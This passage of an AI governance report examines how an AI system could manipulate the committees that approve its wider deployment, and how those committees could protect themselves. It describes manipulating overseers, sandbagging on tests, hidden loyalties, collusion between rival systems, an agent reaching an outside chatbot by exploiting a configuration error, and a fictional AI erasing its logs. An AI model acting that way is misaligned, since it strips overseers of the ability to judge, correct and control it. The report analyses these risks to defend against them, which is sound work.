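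*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a test on real conversations with a mental health chatbot, although the detector looked for signs of suicide and self-harm rather than manipulation. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such signs in 6 (1%). The detector caught all 6 and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, a false alarm rate of 0.8%, so only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. That is acceptable when a clinician checks each flag and a missed case could lead to a death, but it would be a weak basis for accusing an assistant of manipulation.

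Asking committee members whether they noticed any manipulation is not a reliable alternative, because people often miss it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot instructed to steer them at ten points. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, and 80% of them flagged none of the ten. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time, but followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time.

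The researchers also tested an animated dog that barked when a separate model detected manipulation. Judged against the script, the detector wrongly flagged between four and five of every 18 ordinary messages and missed about 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations. The warnings still helped, as people who could simply dismiss them followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people who saw no warnings. Requiring a written reply to each warning did not clearly help. People with dismissable warnings were no better at recognising manipulation, so they may just have become more cautious. If so, frequent false alarms could also make officials reject good advice.

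Even an inaccurate detector can be useful for comparing large groups of conversations. Suppose GPT-5.4 checks 1,000 conversations about the assistant's own deployment and 1,000 about a rival's for manipulation. If neither set contains any, it should flag about 10% of each. If a tenth of the first set is manipulative, it should flag about 16% of that set. About 450 conversations in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. The overseer would then know to look more closely at the first set, though not which conversations in it were manipulative. This works only if the detector's false alarm rate is the same for both subjects, which people can check by reading a sample from each.

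### Where the influence came from

These methods may show that the assistant's advice was slanted and affected the vote without showing where the slant came from. It could come from a goal the system is pursuing, the developer's training, or instructions that the committee never saw. Srivastav and colleagues cite a report of mental health applications that operators had instructed to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. Someone who read only the conversations might have blamed the model for what its operators told it to do. The committee may also have been responding to ordinary lobbying, with the assistant playing little part.

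| Source of the influence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The slant disappears when an assessor removes the standing instructions and attached files | A fresh copy of the assistant gives the same slanted advice |
| The developer's training | Other customers see the same slant, and it also favours the developer's other products | The slant harms the developer's interests |
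| A goal of the system | The advice favours the system's own use even when its developer and users would lose by it | Instructions or training records fully explain the slant |
| Ordinary lobbying | Officials who never use the assistant changed their minds after meeting the vendor | The argument first appeared in the assistant's answers |

Hidden instructions are usually the easiest to check. Their author could be the vendor, an administrator or an official who wants the proposal to pass.

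The developer's influence is hard to distinguish from a goal of the system's own, because wider use normally benefits both. The most useful questions to ask the system are those on which their interests differ, such as whether to replace it with a newer model from the same company. If the system readily recommends its successor but resists a rival's product, it probably favours the developer. If it resists both and exaggerates the successor's faults, a goal of staying in use becomes more plausible. Its resistance might also come from training text that advises organisations to be cautious about switching software, so the assessor should ask the same questions about unrelated products.

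A slant from training may be accidental or deliberate. Anthropic's August report draws the same distinction for misalignment, as Zvi explains. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the leaders of an AI company could secretly make future systems loyal to themselves, and that those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors. The paper concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but it points out that researchers have already built models that hide their aims until they can act on them. A model with a hidden loyalty might pass every comparison in the table if the assessor never reproduced the conditions that triggered it.

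Davidson and colleagues recommend examining the model, its training data and its training code. A customer usually has access to none of these, and a developer's safety report may not cover the relevant threat. For example, Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm that results largely from the model's own actions, but leaves out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. A customer worried about those threats would need a separate investigation.

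Ordinary lobbying leaves evidence in calendars, emails and expense records, but it can also get mixed up with the assistant's advice. Suppose a vendor's account manager sends an official a list of reasons to approve the email proposal. The official attaches the list to a question for the assistant, which repeats the reasons as if they were its own analysis. The committee then mistakes the vendor's list for independent support. The overseer can find the account manager's message in the log and rerun the question without it. If the assistant recommends approval in 40 of 50 runs with the list and 12 of 50 without it, the vendor's arguments account for most of the recommendations to approve. If it still recommends approval in 38 of 50 runs without the list, the overseer has to look for another reason, starting with the possibility that the proposal is sound.

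## Deciding who may approve wider deployment, and on what evidence

If an overseer discovers after a vote that the system's advice was slanted, the committee can vote again, but by then staff may already depend on the new access. Rules that apply before the vote can make the decision harder to influence. The six rules below would suit any body that can widen a system's use, from a developer's board to a hospital's procurement committee. They don't require that body to know whether the system is misaligned, which the available tests often can't show.

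### Six rules for an approving body

Some of the people who decide on wider deployment should not use the system in their own work. They lose little by refusing, and they haven't come to trust the system through everyday use. A committee of ten could reserve four seats for such people and require at least six votes in total, including at least two from non-users. A proposal that all six users supported and all four non-users opposed would then fail. The drawback is that non-users know less about what the system does well. The rule also doesn't work if the non-users get their facts from colleagues who got them from the system.

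Independence from the developer is harder to arrange. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders also gain from a release. In November 2026 the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company.

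Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered this access much narrower than the company had promised. One said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. An assessor working under these terms could still find a faulty test, but would be less likely to learn from an engineer that nobody reads the results.

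Someone should also write the best case for refusal, working from the original documents and without the system's help, because committees usually read a proposal written by people who want it approved. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. This record is useful, but it is still a case for approval. A good case for refusal might take a skilled person a week. It becomes a formality if the writer's manager sponsors the proposal or if the committee can ignore the objections, so the committee should have to answer each one in writing.

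The facts most likely to change the decision should come from evidence that the system neither produced nor selected. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting, about the company's long risk reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If staff use a model to help them choose, the model also influences what they include. A complete ban on AI-assisted evidence would require much more human work, because AI tools now help to build the tests. A committee could instead list the five facts that matter most before it sees any results and have people check those, but this fails if the checkers ask the system where to look.

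Critics need a way to reach the approving body that doesn't pass through the system, its sponsor or their own manager. An assistant that summarises complaints could weaken one without anybody noticing. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. That group might therefore have to decide whether to publicise the failure of a safeguard it had recommended. An open channel attracts weak and malicious complaints, which take time to check. Anonymity offers little protection when only a few people could have known about the fault.

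Approval should lapse unless the body renews it. Suppose each of ten members has a 50% chance of wanting to keep a system, and any decision takes six votes. If the system stays until six members vote to remove it, they remove it 38% of the time. If it is removed unless six members vote to keep it, that figure rises to 62%, because a tie now leads to removal. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, which is a weaker safeguard than letting an approval lapse.

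Renewing 40 approvals, each needing 30 hours of review twice a year, would take an organisation 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time job. Busy reviewers may start renewing everything, or automatically extend approvals when a review is late. A system whose review is late should instead return to its previous, narrower access. An approval should also end early if the system gets a major update, since the new version can be noticeably more persuasive than the one the committee approved.

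The organisation should also rehearse withdrawing the system. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but giving the order can take much longer. On 20 September 2026 one of its research agents exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A rehearsal should therefore test who can order a withdrawal and how staff would work without the system, as well as whether the switch works. It would slow work for a day or so, and the organisation would learn little from it if it picked a quiet day or exempted the offices that depend on the system most.

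### A safety case that covers manipulation

A safety case would have to explain why the system could not or would not manipulate people into approving it. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to predict.

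*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that a safety case for using a model inside the company that developed it should treat manipulation as a separate threat. It defines a manipulation attack as a misaligned system's attempt to sway employees towards outcomes that help the system and harm the employees or the company. This definition is broader than the one used so far in this report because it includes reasoned argument as well as deception, bribes and threats. In one of the paper's examples, a system does useful safety research and then cites its good record when asking for broader access, which is very close to the claim about wider deployment.

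Their sample safety case is meant to show that a model won't copy its own weights out of the company, for instance that the chance of this is at most one in a million per year. An approving body would need to replace this with a claim about its own decision, such as "The system will not manipulate us into approving a use that we would otherwise refuse." A developer could support that claim by showing that the system can't manipulate the body in this way, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

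The argument from inability can be direct or indirect. A direct argument relies on experiments in which the model tries to manipulate people in realistic settings and fails. The testers first have to remove the model's trained reluctance to manipulate, or its failures may show only that it refused. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If it never succeeds at all, the number of attempts $n$ must satisfy:

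$$(1-0.001)^{n} \le 0.01$$

This takes about 4,600 attempts for each task, or about 6,600 if one attempt succeeds. By comparison, the contest between AI and human experts involved 6,923 people in total. Few developers would run a direct test that large for even one task, let alone repeat it after every update.

An indirect argument is that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. The paper lists three: understanding its own situation, planning strategically, and working out what other people believe and want. This argument is weaker because it holds only if the list is complete and strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans poorly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

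The paper said in July 2025 that current systems were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation and that developers could rely on inability arguments. The persuasion results of June 2026 make those arguments much harder to rely on. A developer can no longer reassure a committee that its model is less persuasive than the lobbyists and salespeople the committee already deals with. The results don't refute the inability argument, since changing a stranger's mind about a policy is easier than getting an official to grant access that the rules forbid. But getting ordinary approval for wider use breaks no rules, so it looks more like the task on which AI beat the experts.

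Weak planning is now a better basis than weak persuasion for arguing that a system couldn't win wider deployment, because public models have done poorly at open-ended work. But a system may need little planning if one good conversation before a vote is enough, and planning is improving quickly. Any safety case that relies on weak planning should therefore expire early.

A model might also fail these tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, testers can add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse, but one that is sandbagging may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. Testers can also vary the setting and look for sudden improvements when the model seems to treat it as unmonitored. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that no existing method gives complete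 assurance.

Developers who argue from trustworthiness accept that the system could manipulate people but claim that it reliably wouldn't. Dassanayake and colleagues expect developers to need this argument eventually, as systems become too capable for the other arguments to work. They describe two sources of evidence. One is a simulated workplace where the model is tempted to manipulate someone, such as a fake employee with the power to grant it access. The other is a training record showing that manipulative behaviour became rarer as the developer penalised it. A model that recognises the simulation, or learns during training to hide the behaviour, would produce the same evidence as an honest one. Dassanayake and colleagues conclude that current evidence of this kind can support other arguments but isn't enough for a safety case on its own.

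An approving body therefore can't expect a developer to prove that its system had no influence on the decision. It can ask the developer to state in the safety case that this can't be proved, and then record how the committee protected itself from such influence, for example that four members had never used the system and that people checked the five most important facts.

### A rival's system as second adviser

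A committee could give the same file to a rival developer's system and ask it for reasons to refuse wider deployment. That system was trained differently, and its developer would profit from exposing a competitor's faults. The extra answers cost little, but a second company may see confidential documents.

One objection is that the two systems might collude. They could also miss the same flaw without any agreement, because they learned from much of the same text. Suppose the second system would normally catch a share $d$ of serious flaws, but there is a chance $c$ that it colludes with the first or shares its blind spot. The chance that it fails to report a flaw is:

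$$P(\text{missed}) = c + (1-c)(1-d)$$

If $d$ is 80% and the systems are fully independent, the second adviser misses 20% of flaws. If $c$ is 25%, it misses 40%, and if $c$ is 50%, it misses 60%. A second adviser still helps, but its agreement with the first should reassure the committee much less than the 80% suggests. An organisation can estimate shared blind spots by planting flaws in old proposals and counting how many both systems miss, but it can't measure collusion this way if the systems recognise the test.

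People may also not know which adviser to believe. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the American government has two rival AI systems examine each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to the most suspicious things Elara-3 has done, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging that it is more likely than not to be misaligned. Agent-4 has also secretly colluded with a Chinese system. A committee may likewise have to decide what to do when its advisers disagree and it can't resolve the disagreement.

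The committee can decide in advance to treat a serious disagreement between the two systems as a reason to wait while people check specific facts. A person can look up whether "the security test on 3 March failed", but not whether "the other system seems evasive". However, a rival system could stall everything by objecting. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals have serious flaws, and the second system objects to 16 of those and to 24 of the 80 sound ones. Sixty per cent of its objections would be wrong, and the committee would have to check 40 proposals to find 16 with serious flaws. That is practical if each check takes a day, but not if it takes a month.

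### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Its definition includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An official who decides how much access an AI system gets could be such a decision-maker, so the code could cover this threat, though it doesn't mention it specifically.

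OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code, but describes manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no capability levels for it. It also says that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing models beforehand. That is reasonable for election interference, which happens after release, but such monitoring starts too late to protect the decision to release. The framework does set tentative levels for loss of control, including for models that evade monitoring, but none of its examples involves a model persuading the people who approve its release.

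OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as its own category, but the 2025 version dropped that category. The company is revising its rules again, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a critical level for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It classes this as misuse, meaning manipulation by a person using a model rather than by the model itself. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 scaling policy because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes closer to the claim than the other companies' frameworks do, because it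 lists undermining government decisions among the ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophe.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. This improves on the practice of the fictional OpenBrain, which counted only external release as deployment.

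The model could also influence people during the second stage, when employees use it for real work and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses what it learns from this stage to decide about release. Some of the people who supply that evidence will have relied on the model for weeks, and the model may have read what they say about it to each other. A review of its alignment might not examine either problem.

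Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait delays the point at which a model could start helping to build its successor, a step few outsiders would know about. It also gives reviewers time to find reasons to refuse, if someone is assigned to look for them. It would do less to counter persuasion, whose effects can last longer than two weeks even if staff stop talking to the model.

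### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (TensorFeed). New York's RAISE Act (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*) and an Illinois law (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) take effect in January 2027. All three apply to large developers of frontier models.

| Law | Relevant duties | Bearing on influence over approval |
|---|---|---|
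| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Direct but narrow |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Indirect, through disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |

SB 53 comes closest to addressing this problem. Its critical incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Faking a safety result to win approval might qualify, but giving a committee a true but one-sided summary probably wouldn't. The law also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel, which they could use to warn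 that an approval was based on slanted evidence. It doesn't give the same protection to salespeople or a customer's staff who notice the problem.

A duty to report incidents applies only once someone recognises an incident, and people who have been persuaded seldom do. Illinois's audits could help, because an auditor who hasn't used the system might reread the approval file. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework will find nothing wrong if the framework doesn't cover influence over approval. OpenAI supports two California bills that would set up independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Those standards could include checking who and what influenced each approval.

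None of the three laws governs a hospital or ministry that decides to give a purchased assistant more access. These customers would have to adopt the six rules themselves or write them into their contracts.

### The case against stricter rules

Delaying deployment also harms people. If a system would catch cancers that doctors miss, more of those cancers go undetected with every month of review. Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, because of these benefits and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still favours slowing down, and proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best standards Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

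Developers already accept some delay. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has postponed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its own safety standards, and acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But these companies chose their own delays and could end them. A small hospital would find it harder to pay for independent reviewers and a second adviser.

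A rough calculation shows when the rules are worth their cost. Suppose an organisation considers 20 proposals a year, each worth £10,000 a week, and the rules delay each by six weeks. The delays cost £1.2 million a year. If one proposal in 20 has a serious flaw and the rules catch 60% of such flaws, they prevent 0.6 bad approvals a year, so they are worth their cost only if the average bad approval would cost more than £2 million. An assistant that can authorise payments or edit its own logs might do that much damage, but one that only sorts post is unlikely to.

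Strict rules can also undermine their own purpose. Staff who wait months for permission may use an unapproved assistant on their own phones, where nobody keeps a log. Reviewers who work without AI may miss faults that a good system would have found. If the committee gets blamed for every bad approval but never for a needless refusal, it will refuse too often.

These objections support a lighter process for small decisions, such as a two-week pilot that anyone can cancel. The full rules make most sense when an approval would be hard to reverse, or would give the system influence over its own tests, logs or critics. However, a manager or the system itself could split a large request into small ones to avoid the full rules. The committee should therefore review the system's total access every six months and ask whether it would have approved all of that access in a single vote.
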